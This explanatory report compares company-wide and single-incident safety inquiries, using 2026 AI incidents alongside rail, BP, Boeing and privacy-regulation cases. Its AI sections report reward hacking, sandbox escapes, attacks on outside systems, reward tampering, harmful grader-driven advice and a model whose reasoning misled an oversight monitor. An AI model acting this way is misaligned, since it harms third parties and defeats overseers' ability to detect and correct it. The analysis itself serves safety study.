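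A deeper shared cause could lie in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a training environment has a flaw, the model may earn the reward through a shortcut, without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In some flawed environments, cheating is the only way to succeed.

Anthropic had known about this problem for some time. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes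 dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

Supporters of organizational investigations look for this kind of evidence, because the same backlog could affect every model trained on those environments. But the spring 2026 backlog can't explain the January incident, and Anthropic says the early version of Opus 4.6 involved was trained on a significantly different mix of environments.

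Anthropic tested the effect of such flaws by training one of its Opus-class models on 80 real environments that its models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had found exploitable. The trained model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward system and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

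In a later simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that a version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

The comparison with the model's earlier version makes this the best causal evidence from any of the 2026 investigations. It shows that flawed environments can produce severe misbehaviour, and that the resulting habits can spread to tasks unlike those in training. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the flaws, while its commercial models had trained on a mixture that included many sound environments. The experiment also can't show how much flawed environments contribute to a model's behaviour at ordinary levels of exposure. Anthropic does not believe that they were the only cause.

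Anthropic's search for the origin of biased reasoning was less conclusive. An automated classifier detected mild forms in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes for five models, but the rate did not rise during training, as it should have if the environments were rewarding the habit. Anthropic found no single root cause and could not explain why the problem seemed so severe in Mythos 5. Adding training environments designed to teach good behaviour did reduce biased reasoning, which suggests that a company-wide remedy can help even when nobody knows exactly where the problem started.

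### What set Mythos 5 apart

The main evidence against a shared cause is that Mythos 5 behaved much worse than related models. Anthropic compared its models in simulations. One was a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, in which researchers counted severely harmful actions such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Others were ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

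| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in the programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action more than twice as often as any other model. A practice common to all of Anthropic's models should not produce so large a gap by itself, so something about this model or how Anthropic trained it must have mattered.

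But none of the others scored zero. Anthropic emphasizes that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, at just over 30 percent, but they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The results look like a tendency that all the company's models had to some extent, plus a large additional problem in one of them.

Mythos 5 stands out less in the programming tasks. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, and Opus 4.6 tried almost as often. The rates are mostly lower in newer models, which suggests that changes in Anthropic's training have helped several models. In another set of simulations, which scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and the two newest averaged below 2. Mythos 5 was therefore not unusually prone to biased reasoning in general, even though its biased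 reasoning led to one of the most serious real incidents.

An automated auditor in the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake. The results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what any of them would do on the real internet.

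Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking challenge on the live internet 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 Mythos 5 runs, nine of which went beyond the test's scope. If those 43 runs are among the 122, Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21 percent of its runs, and the other models together in about 1 percent of theirs.

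This is strong evidence for a model-specific cause, because the models faced the same challenge. The misconfigured environments in Anthropic's tests also can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 still went too far when the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access.

The two sets of evidence support different remedies. If Anthropic had only withdrawn Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst, it would still have run the next model in the same poorly isolated tests. Isolating those tests would have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins, but Mythos 5 would have been just as reckless when another organization gave it internet access. Anthropic needed both remedies, and it could choose them because it had compared its models as well as examining each one.

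A company-wide safeguard can also fail because of one model's habits. In Anthropic's test, a monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident. The model's written claims that it was in a simulation had misled the monitor. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. The same monitor would have caught the Opus 4.7 incident, so investigating Opus 4.7 alone would have given the company false confidence in a tool it meant to use on other models too.

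### Patterns across developers

Some shared causes may not be specific to one developer. Impossible tasks contributed to the trouble at OpenAI, where agents looked for ways to cheat on problems that had no legitimate solution. At Anthropic, the early Opus 4.6 and the internal research model both began looking elsewhere when they could not reach their intended targets. Both companies reward agents for completing tasks and give them a long time to keep trying, so the persistence that is useful on a possible task can become dangerous on an impossible one.

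METR's May 2026 count of 44 incidents across developers also raises the question of whether some patterns are industry-wide. Сизов compares the behaviour that Anthropic disclosed in October with reports that groups of OpenAI agents had worked together to break into websites in search of information, including some run by the Australian government.

An investigation of only one company would struggle to tell that company's failings from habits common across the field. If every developer's tests contain impossible tasks, finding them at Anthropic doesn't show that Anthropic is unusually careless, though it still needs to fix them. In August, Anthropic asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they begin. Other developers could adopt the same check without waiting for an investigation of their own.

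## What company-wide safety inquiries achieved

It is too early to know whether the 2026 inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic will prevent later failures. But enough time has passed to see some of what followed earlier inquiries at the oil company BP, the aircraft maker Boeing and two American railroads, where investigators looked beyond a single accident to how the whole company worked.

### Metro-North

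Metro-North is a commuter railroad that runs north from New York City into its suburbs and Connecticut. Between May 2013 and March 2014 it had five serious accidents, which killed six people and injured 126.

| Date | What happened | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2013 | A passenger train derailed in Bridgeport and another train hit it | A track joint had broken after Metro-North put off maintenance |
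| May 28, 2013 | A train killed a track foreman in West Haven | A trainee controller had reopened the track he was working on |
| July 18, 2013 | A freight train derailed on Metro-North's track in the Bronx | The track had deteriorated after Metro-North put off maintenance |
| December 1, 2013 | A passenger train took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph and derailed in the Bronx, killing four | The engineer had fallen asleep and had undiagnosed sleep apnea |
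| March 10, 2014 | A train killed an electrician in Manhattan | He was outside the area that Metro-North had closed to trains |

The NTSB first investigated each accident separately. Early findings from the five cases led it to open a special investigation of Metro-North as a whole, METRO Magazine reported, so this was in practice a graduated inquiry. In November 2014, the NTSB (2014) concluded that Metro-North had not used its safety programs effectively, had investigated its own accidents poorly and had left known faults uncorrected. The board also criticised the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail-safety regulator, for reducing its presence at Metro-North while the track was getting worse.

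Deferred track maintenance is the clearest shared cause, and it contributed to two of the five accidents. Others involved a sleeping engineer and a trainee's mistake, which have much less in common with worn track.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had already carried out its own company-wide review, which it began 15 days after the December derailment. According to its report, *Operation Deep Dive* (2014), more than 60 experts in 14 teams spent 60 days reading records, riding trains, walking the tracks and interviewing staff. They concluded that Metro-North put too much emphasis on running on time and that its safety department and training were ineffective.

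Much of their evidence was specific enough for others to check. Supervisors did not test whether engineers obeyed stop signals on the main tracks, because they put keeping trains on time first. About half the dispatchers had less than three years' experience. The teams also learned that staff had sometimes accidentally removed the blocks that keep trains off closed track, the mistake that killed the foreman in West Haven. An investigator who looked only at that accident might have treated it as one trainee's error.

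The FRA published its findings in March 2014, three months after starting the inquiry. A wide inquiry can therefore be quick, at least when a regulator already knows the company and can send 60 people. But the FRA was reviewing a railroad it had supervised badly, and it took a separate body, the NTSB, to examine the FRA's part in the accidents.

Metro-North corrected some problems while the teams were still at work. The FRA gave it until May 17 to submit a plan for all the required actions and arranged to meet its managers every month. A separate FRA emergency order had required it to modify its signals to keep trains within speed limits. Metro-North later began screening its engineers for sleep apnea.

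Eleven weeks after the NTSB's special report, a Metro-North train hit an SUV at a crossing in Valhalla, New York. The SUV's driver and five train passengers died, making this crash deadlier than any of the earlier five.

The Valhalla crash did not share the other accidents' causes. The NTSB's *Highway-Railroad Grade Crossing Collision* attributes it to the driver, who moved onto the tracks after the crossing's warning system had activated. Mid-Hudson News' *NTSB finds driver action, third rail key factors in deadly Valhalla rail* (2017) reports that investigators ruled out the condition of the track and the engineer's performance. The FRA had found that Metro-North was breaking several federal rules on running trains over crossings in certain conditions, but the lights and gate worked at Valhalla, so that finding does not appear to have been a missed warning of the crash.

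Metro-North's equipment did make the crash worse. The collision tore loose the third rail, which powers the trains, and about 343 feet of it went into the first passenger car. METRO Magazine's *Driver's actions led to Metro-North grade crossing collision, NTSB finds* (2017) reports that Metro-North had not built the rail to break away in a controlled manner. One of the FRA's 14 teams had covered electric traction, but the FRA's findings did not mention this hazard. Even an inquiry into a whole company can miss a danger that has not yet contributed to an accident there. After Valhalla, the NTSB also sent recommendations to several other railroads, so other railroads probably used the design too.

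Counting Valhalla as a failure of the two inquiries would be unfair, but it is hard to show that they succeeded. No derailment appears to have killed a Metro-North passenger since December 2013. None had in the railroad's first 30 years either, so a decade without such a death is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

### Norfolk Southern

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, caught fire and released hazardous chemicals. Thousands of people had to leave their homes. On March 7 the NTSB opened a special investigation into the company's organization and safety culture. Stephens (2023), in *NTSB launches special investigation of Norfolk Southern safety practices*, notes that it was the board's first such inquiry into a railroad since the one into Metro-North.

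The NTSB (2023) cited five very different accidents since December 2021. In Pennsylvania, the operator of a track machine reversed into a contractor. In Alabama, a trainee conductor died when a locomotive struck a piece of steel sticking out of a parked train. Trains derailed in East Palestine and near Springfield, Ohio, and a dump truck killed a conductor at a steel plant in Cleveland on the day of the announcement. The closest match was between East Palestine and a 2022 derailment in Sandusky, Ohio, which the board also planned to review. A failed bearing on a freight car caused the East Palestine derailment, and the FRA blamed the Sandusky derailment on a failed wheel bearing on a locomotive.

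The board said only that organizational factors "may be involved". It opened the inquiry because of the number and seriousness of the accidents, and had not yet found a shared cause.

In April 2024 the NTSB (2024) surveyed Norfolk Southern's workforce about safety. More than three and a half years after opening the investigation, it does not appear to have published a final report, and it may never have reached a conclusion. By contrast, it reported on Metro-North within 18 months of the first accident.

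The NTSB's investigation of the East Palestine derailment alone was more productive. The board finished it in June 2024 and made 34 recommendations to regulators, industry groups, Norfolk Southern and others. The company says it has carried out every new recommendation addressed to it.

The FRA also reviewed the whole company and published a 143-page report in August 2023. Norfolk Southern had improved since the derailment but was too often willing to meet only the minimum safety requirements, according to Transport Topics' *FRA Finds Norfolk Southern 'Should Be Doing More' on Safety*. The inspectors also criticised its communication and training.

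The FRA had already audited Norfolk Southern's system in 2022, after three employees suffered amputations at work, and it said the company had not responded comprehensively to the recommendations, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. That broad review did not prevent the East Palestine derailment. Nothing suggests that its recommendations would have caught the faulty bearing, but the company's weak response was a warning about how it would treat the next set.

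Norfolk Southern cites its accident record as evidence that it has since reformed. Its statement announcing the 38 percent fall in 2023 appears in AJOT's *Norfolk Southern safety enhancements align with NTSB East Palestine final recommendations*. The Norfolk Southern (2025) safety report gives the 2024 figure, and Railway Age's *NS Issues 2025 Safety Report* gives the latest.

| Year | Improvement the company announced | All train accidents reportable to the FRA, per million train miles |
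|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% fall in the mainline accident rate | More than 4, within about a tenth of the 2022 rate |
| 2024 | 40% fall in the mainline accident rate | 3.19 |
| 2025 | 31% fall in the rate for all reportable train accidents | 2.19 (preliminary) |

The 38 percent figure covers only accidents on main lines. The broader federal measure, which includes accidents in rail yards, changed by only about a tenth between 2022 and 2023. Both figures can be right, because many accidents happen at low speed in yards, but the company's choice makes its first year of reform look much better. The later improvement is more convincing, because by 2025 the broader rate was about half its 2022 and 2023 levels. Railroads report these accidents to the FRA themselves, so the federal data can be used to check the company's choice of measure, but it is not an independent count.

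The special investigation deserves little of the credit, since it has produced no recommendations. Its announcement may have pressured managers, but so did the derailment, which cost the company more than a billion dollars. Norfolk Southern also hired a safety consultant and improved its trackside detectors for overheating bearings.

*Two freight railroads account for half of industry safety problems* (2026), from the left-wing newspaper People's World, describes a worse record. It reports that Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific together accounted for half of the industry's accidents and federal citations in fiscal 2025. But Union Pacific is the country's biggest freight railroad, and large companies will have more of both, so these shares do not show how dangerous either railroad is per mile its trains travel.

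Norfolk Southern has continued to have serious accidents. In March 2024, one of its trains ran into the back of another. The NTSB attributed the collision to an engineer who had not followed the rules for restricted speed. In July 2025, 24 cars derailed near Browns, Illinois, and hit a stationary train. Two people were injured and hazardous materials leaked. *Poor Procedures Led to Derailment, HazMat Release* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NTSB blamed inadequate procedures for repairs, testing and coordination between the track and signal departments. This may be a recurrence of the poor communication that the FRA had criticised two years earlier, but the resemblance is loose.

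### BP

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, widened the scope before finishing its own inquiry. That August it urgently recommended that BP set up an independent review of its management. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. Its members included the safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Douglas Wiegmann.

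BP asked the panel to assess its corporate safety culture and how well it oversaw safety at its five American refineries, according to the Department of Energy (2007). The panel could therefore trace causes to head office, but its mandate excluded BP's oil wells, pipelines and foreign refineries.

The panel reported in January 2007 that all five refineries had serious deficiencies in process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls, and had reduced injuries. A refinery with very few minor injuries can still be close to an explosion, but the panel, as quoted by Izundu, found that BP had mistakenly treated its declining injury rates "as an indication of acceptable process safety performance".

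The panel made ten recommendations, including an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years, according to Fox News' *Report cites unsafe conditions at BP refineries before deadly Texas City explosion*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board separately called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and adopt new measures of safety performance. BP chose a member of the panel as its monitor and began introducing a common management system across the company.

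On April 20, 2010, BP lost control of a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had leased from the drilling company Transocean, killed 11 workers and began one of the largest oil spills in history. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost anyone a day's work.

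BP and Transocean had again relied too much on a good injury record. After investigating the disaster, the CSB criticised both companies for concentrating on personal injuries at the expense of major hazards. The document meant to link their safety rules covered hazards such as falls, but not loss of control of the well. Unlike at Valhalla, the later disaster involved a specific weakness that investigators had already identified elsewhere in the company.

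BP also had an earlier sign that its problems extended beyond refineries. In March 2006, while the panel was still working, a corroded BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil. Someone could have expanded the panel's mandate then, or opened a second inquiry.

A wider mandate might well not have prevented the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Drilling a deep well has different hazards from running a refinery, and Transocean's crew operated the rig. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that the underlying causes extended to the whole industry and its regulators, so even an inquiry into all of BP would not have addressed some of them.

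BP also struggled to fix problems the panel had examined. In October 2009 the federal workplace regulator proposed $87 million in fines over Texas City, mostly because it believed BP had not corrected hazards it had promised to fix after the explosion. BP contested the fines before settling. If BP did not finish the repairs at the refinery that had exploded, a recommendation about its oil rigs might have had little effect.

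Even so, the panel's scope was too narrow for its main finding. Senior management decides how a company measures safety, and BP's managers used injury rates in more than one business. Once the panel had found that this was a mistake in refining, it would have taken little effort to check whether BP was making the same mistake offshore. The panel did not need to inspect every rig, but somebody should have been responsible for finding out whether its conclusion applied to the rest of the company.

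An AI developer's inquiry could have the same gap if it covered only commercial products. At OpenAI, such an inquiry would have excluded the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Boeing

Boeing fixed one fault and then had a dangerous failure of another kind. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

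Boeing changed the software so that it compared readings from two sensors, acted only once each time the sensors detected a problem, and could not overpower the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also required new pilot training before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. No later crash appears to have had the same cause, so this single-system fix was effective.

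On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the plane, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the work, so no one knew to check the bolts.

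The NTSB traced this single failure to Boeing's management. It found in June 2025 that the company had not given factory workers adequate training, guidance or oversight for removing and replacing parts. It also faulted the FAA for not dealing with repeated problems in that process.

The FAA had widened its own inquiry much sooner. Within weeks of the blowout it limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build and sent auditors to Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made the fuselage. In six weeks the auditors found many breaches of quality-control rules. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 audits of its MAX production.

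Better flight-control software would not have fixed the loose bolts, but a broader inquiry after the crashes probably could have found the trouble in the factory, since the auditors needed only six weeks to find it. In December 2019, Ed Pierson, a former manager at the factory, told Congress that he had warned Boeing in 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes and had urged it to pause production.

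In December 2020, Congress passed a law ordering a company-wide review of Boeing's safety culture. But the FAA did not name the expert panel until January 2023, and the panel reported in February 2024, seven weeks after the door plug blew out. The panel made 53 recommendations. It found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture, and that some staff feared retaliation for raising concerns.

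Pressure to deliver planes quickly may have contributed to both the software and door-plug failures. That explanation is plausible but vague, and the crashes mainly involved design and certification, while the door-plug failure involved factory records. Boeing's experience is better evidence for auditing other parts of a company soon after a disaster than for believing that all its failures have one source.

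### What four cases can show

These four companies are well known because they had several disasters. A company that had one accident, accepted a broad inquiry and then operated safely for 20 years would attract less attention. So these cases can't show how often wide inquiries succeed, nor can they show whether narrow ones would have done better at the same companies. They do show that a wide inquiry does not guarantee safety. It can fall short, for example, because its mandate is too small, as with BP's panel, or because it reports too late, as with Boeing's.

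Improvement after an inquiry can also be luck. Suppose 20 railroads each average one serious accident a year, at random. In any year there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will have four or more. A regulator that investigates that railroad can expect only one accident there the following year, even if nobody changes anything. Metro-North and Norfolk Southern both came under investigation after unusually bad periods, so some improvement was likely anyway.

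A comparison group would help to show whether accident rates changed because of reform or by chance. The FRA came close to creating one in 2023, when it promised similar safety-culture reviews at the other major freight railroads, but it had set no timetable, according to Insurance Journal (2023). If the FRA had reviewed the railroads in random order, researchers could have compared accident rates at those already reviewed with rates at those still waiting.

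There is also little evidence on how well safety boards in general work. Boards usually count how many of their recommendations are carried out. In 2025 the NTSB's rail, pipeline and hazardous-materials office closed 24 recommendations as acceptably resolved, meaning that the recipients did roughly what the board asked. Such counts don't measure whether fewer people died as a result. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy acknowledges in the board's annual report that its full impact "can be difficult to quantify", because its successes are accidents that don't happen.

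No large study appears to have tested whether carrying out a safety board's recommendations reduces accidents. Such a study would be difficult because boards do not choose at random whom to advise, whereas regulators sometimes choose at random which workplaces to inspect. Many recommendations also go to a whole industry at once, which leaves no comparison group.

The closest evidence comes from research on how airlines learn from accidents. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) found that American airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes lead airlines to search more deeply for what went wrong, while repeated similar ones invite a simple answer. The benefit was mainly at specialised airlines, and the study did not test the effect of recommendations. Still, it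 gives some support to comparing different kinds of failure at one company, as the NTSB did at Metro-North.

Company-wide inquiries also use staff who could be investigating something else. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2024* lists railroad and transit accidents that the board could not investigate because of its limited resources. The board used some of those resources for a special investigation of Norfolk Southern but has not yet published a report on it.

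AI developers could provide better evidence than railroads have on whether reforms work. Serious accidents are too rare to show this quickly, but a developer can search millions of transcripts for near misses and count them before and after a change. It could also apply a new review process to some randomly chosen training runs or tests before the others. The comparison would be reliable only if the developer kept the same definition of a near miss throughout and someone outside the company could check the count.

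## What privacy regulators' choices of scope show

Privacy regulators were choosing whether to investigate a product or a company long before anyone investigated a chatbot. They enforce rules on how companies collect, use and share personal data, and one careless practice can affect every product a company sells. Many can also fine a company or order it to stop a practice, which safety boards generally cannot do.

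### Complaints and own-initiative inquiries

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, against them. The commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes two kinds of formal inquiry. One starts from a complaint and usually concerns how the company treated the person who complained. The other is an own-initiative inquiry, which the commission can open without a complaint. Because the commission chooses the subject, it can examine one feature, a practice that runs through several products, or a string of incidents.

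The commission opened a single own-initiative inquiry into 12 data breaches that the University of Limerick reported between November 2018 and January 2020. In six of them, outsiders had used phishing to get into staff email accounts. The commission found that the university had not secured its email service properly, had reported three breaches late, and had been slow to warn the people affected in three serious cases. If it had investigated only one stolen password, it might have concluded only that one employee had been careless. But the commission did not reach its decision until December 2025, almost six years after the last breach, and by then the university had fixed many of the problems.

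Either kind of inquiry can end in a reprimand, a fine or an order to change a practice, but the remedies usually differ in how much they cover. In 2025 the commission reprimanded Cubic Telecom for infringing people's right to see their own data. It fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to China, which affects everyone in Europe who uses the app. Large fines can take years to collect because an Irish court must confirm them first. The commission imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 and collected €125,000.

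The commission can also act without a formal inquiry. In September 2025 an Irish television program alleged that an unnamed company was selling people's precise locations. The commission identified the company and persuaded it to suspend its use of Irish users' location data before the end of the year. The intervention widened when the commission found linked companies in other EU countries and began working with the regulators there.

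In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices most companies' privacy promises. It does not rule on individual complaints. Many of its cases end without a trial in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to duties that often last for years. The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives customers, but it can seek large penalties from one that breaks an order.

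### Facebook's repeated failure

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users in eight ways. One was letting friends' apps collect information that users had chosen to share only with friends. The settlement, which became final in August 2012, covered far more than that feature. It required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, run a privacy program for all its new and existing products, and hire an outside assessor to examine the program every two years for 20 years.

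The same weakness led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Less than two years later, in 2014, an academic named Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook let it collect data about their friends too. By Facebook's estimate, the data of up to 87 million people may have reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the people affected until after the scandal broke in March 2018.

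In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. A company-wide program was therefore in force while Facebook knowingly kept allowing a kind of data collection that the FTC had complained about in 2011.

In its 2017 assessment of the program, the accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy advocacy group that obtained a redacted copy. The assessment covered the two years from February 2015, including the month when Facebook found out about Cambridge Analytica.

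Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, explained how this could happen in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018). The reviews known as audits were attestations, in which an assessor gives an opinion on statements by the company's own managers. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes her point that the process can be circular, because the assessor can certify a company's privacy program by relying on the company's own assertion that the program is reasonable.

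PwC did notice one gap. Facebook required phone makers that built its service into their devices to complete a certification process before it shared data with them, but it gave PwC little evidence that it checked what they said. PwC warned in 2013 that weak monitoring made faulty privacy settings harder to detect. Facebook responded by changing the standard for later assessments, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. If a company can change the test after a poor result, passing a later one is weak evidence that it fixed the problem.

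Gray's most drastic proposal was that the FTC stop relying on these attestations. If it kept using them, Gizmodo reported, she wanted it to specify what assessors must cover, including how personal data moves through a company's systems and any breaches of the order during the review period. A requirement to cover either one might have led PwC to Kogan's app.

The 2012 order was broad, but assessors reviewed the whole program mainly through managers' descriptions of it. They would have learned more about the danger by tracing friends' data to a sample of apps. An outside assessor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by reading its safety policies without examining transcripts and training records.

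### The 2019 order and the case that followed

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for breaking the 2012 order. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*.

The new order gave duties to people throughout the company. Facebook's board had to form an independent privacy committee, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally, and staff had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. The order also covered Instagram and WhatsApp. Assessors now had to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely mainly on managers' statements, which addressed much of Gray's criticism.

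In May 2023 the FTC began trying to tighten the order again. It alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had broken both earlier orders. Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off an app's access to a person's data if the person hadn't used the app for 90 days, but some apps kept their access until mid-2020. The FTC also accused it of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids service from late 2017 until mid-2019. The outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program that the FTC considered a substantial risk to the public.

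Most of the alleged deception happened before the new order took effect in 2020, so it is weak evidence that the order failed. The assessor's findings are more relevant, and they can be read as evidence that the order failed or that it worked. Meta's program still had serious faults after a record penalty, but this time the assessor reported them.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of people under 18. Meta would also have to stop launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy program met the order's requirements. This pause resembles what some people want for AI developers, because a weakness in the company's program would delay every new product. But broad remedies need a link to the original offence. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the action, questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was related closely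 enough to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*.

Meta has fought the proposal since 2023. It answered the FTC's allegations in a 179-page filing and sued to stop the proceeding. It lost an early round in court, as The Record reported in *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. The FTC then ruled, in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, that it could modify a consent order. Commissioner Ferguson agreed and added that modifying an order differs from enforcing it, because modification cannot compel a company to comply.

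An appeals court has since revived Meta's lawsuit. In April 2026 the government asked a federal court in Washington to reject Meta's renewed attempt to halt the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have changed the order yet, more than three and a half years after proposing the change.

The orders have a reasonable defence. Without the 2012 order, the FTC would have been dealing with a first offence and probably could not have obtained a penalty anywhere near $5 billion. The three commissioners who approved the 2019 settlement argued that a trial would have taken years and that the FTC would probably have won less. The FTC can also improve its orders, as it did with the rules for assessors. Facebook's failures became public, but nobody can count the privacy violations that its reviews prevented.

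Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, replied that it left Facebook's business model intact. The company still earned more by collecting more data, so extra paperwork would not change what its managers wanted. This objection would also apply to an AI developer that adopted new safety reviews while still rewarding its teams mainly for releasing models quickly.

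### ChatGPT in Italy and Canada

By contrast, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, began its scrutiny of OpenAI with one product, ChatGPT. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. By the end of the month the Garante had issued an emergency order against the service, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check, telling people more about how it used their data, and giving them a way to object to the use of their data in training.

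The Garante continued to investigate, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered a public information campaign. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and was not open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The inquiry began with one product, but the finding about training data concerned a practice that could affect all of OpenAI's models.

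Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI. It did not clear the company. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time of the fault, but in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision, it set up an Irish company, which made the Irish commission its lead regulator.

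The emergency order therefore achieved more than the fine. It was narrow and fast, and OpenAI changed the product within weeks. The broader findings about training data came after 20 months, and the annulment left them without legal effect.

Canada's investigation of OpenAI took even longer. The federal privacy commissioner opened it in April 2023 after a complaint, and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined. They published their findings on May 6, 2026. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI innovation meets privacy regulation* (2026), they examined how OpenAI had obtained training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and whether this complied with federal and provincial law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* describes the outcomes under the different laws and OpenAI's commitments in response.

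OpenAI had removed both models from ChatGPT at least a year before the findings came out. If the regulators had looked only for faults in the models' answers, their work would have been mostly of historical interest. But their questions about collecting training data still apply to later models.

### Grok's failures in 2025 and early 2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk. People can use it on its own website and app or on X, Musk's social network, where the @Grok account replies to posts in public. Grok failed publicly so often in 2025 that its case is a good way to test whether regulators notice a pattern.

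| Date | What happened | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had changed the prompt without approval |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt |
| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | An update had activated old code and instructions that led Grok to echo extremist posts for 16 hours |
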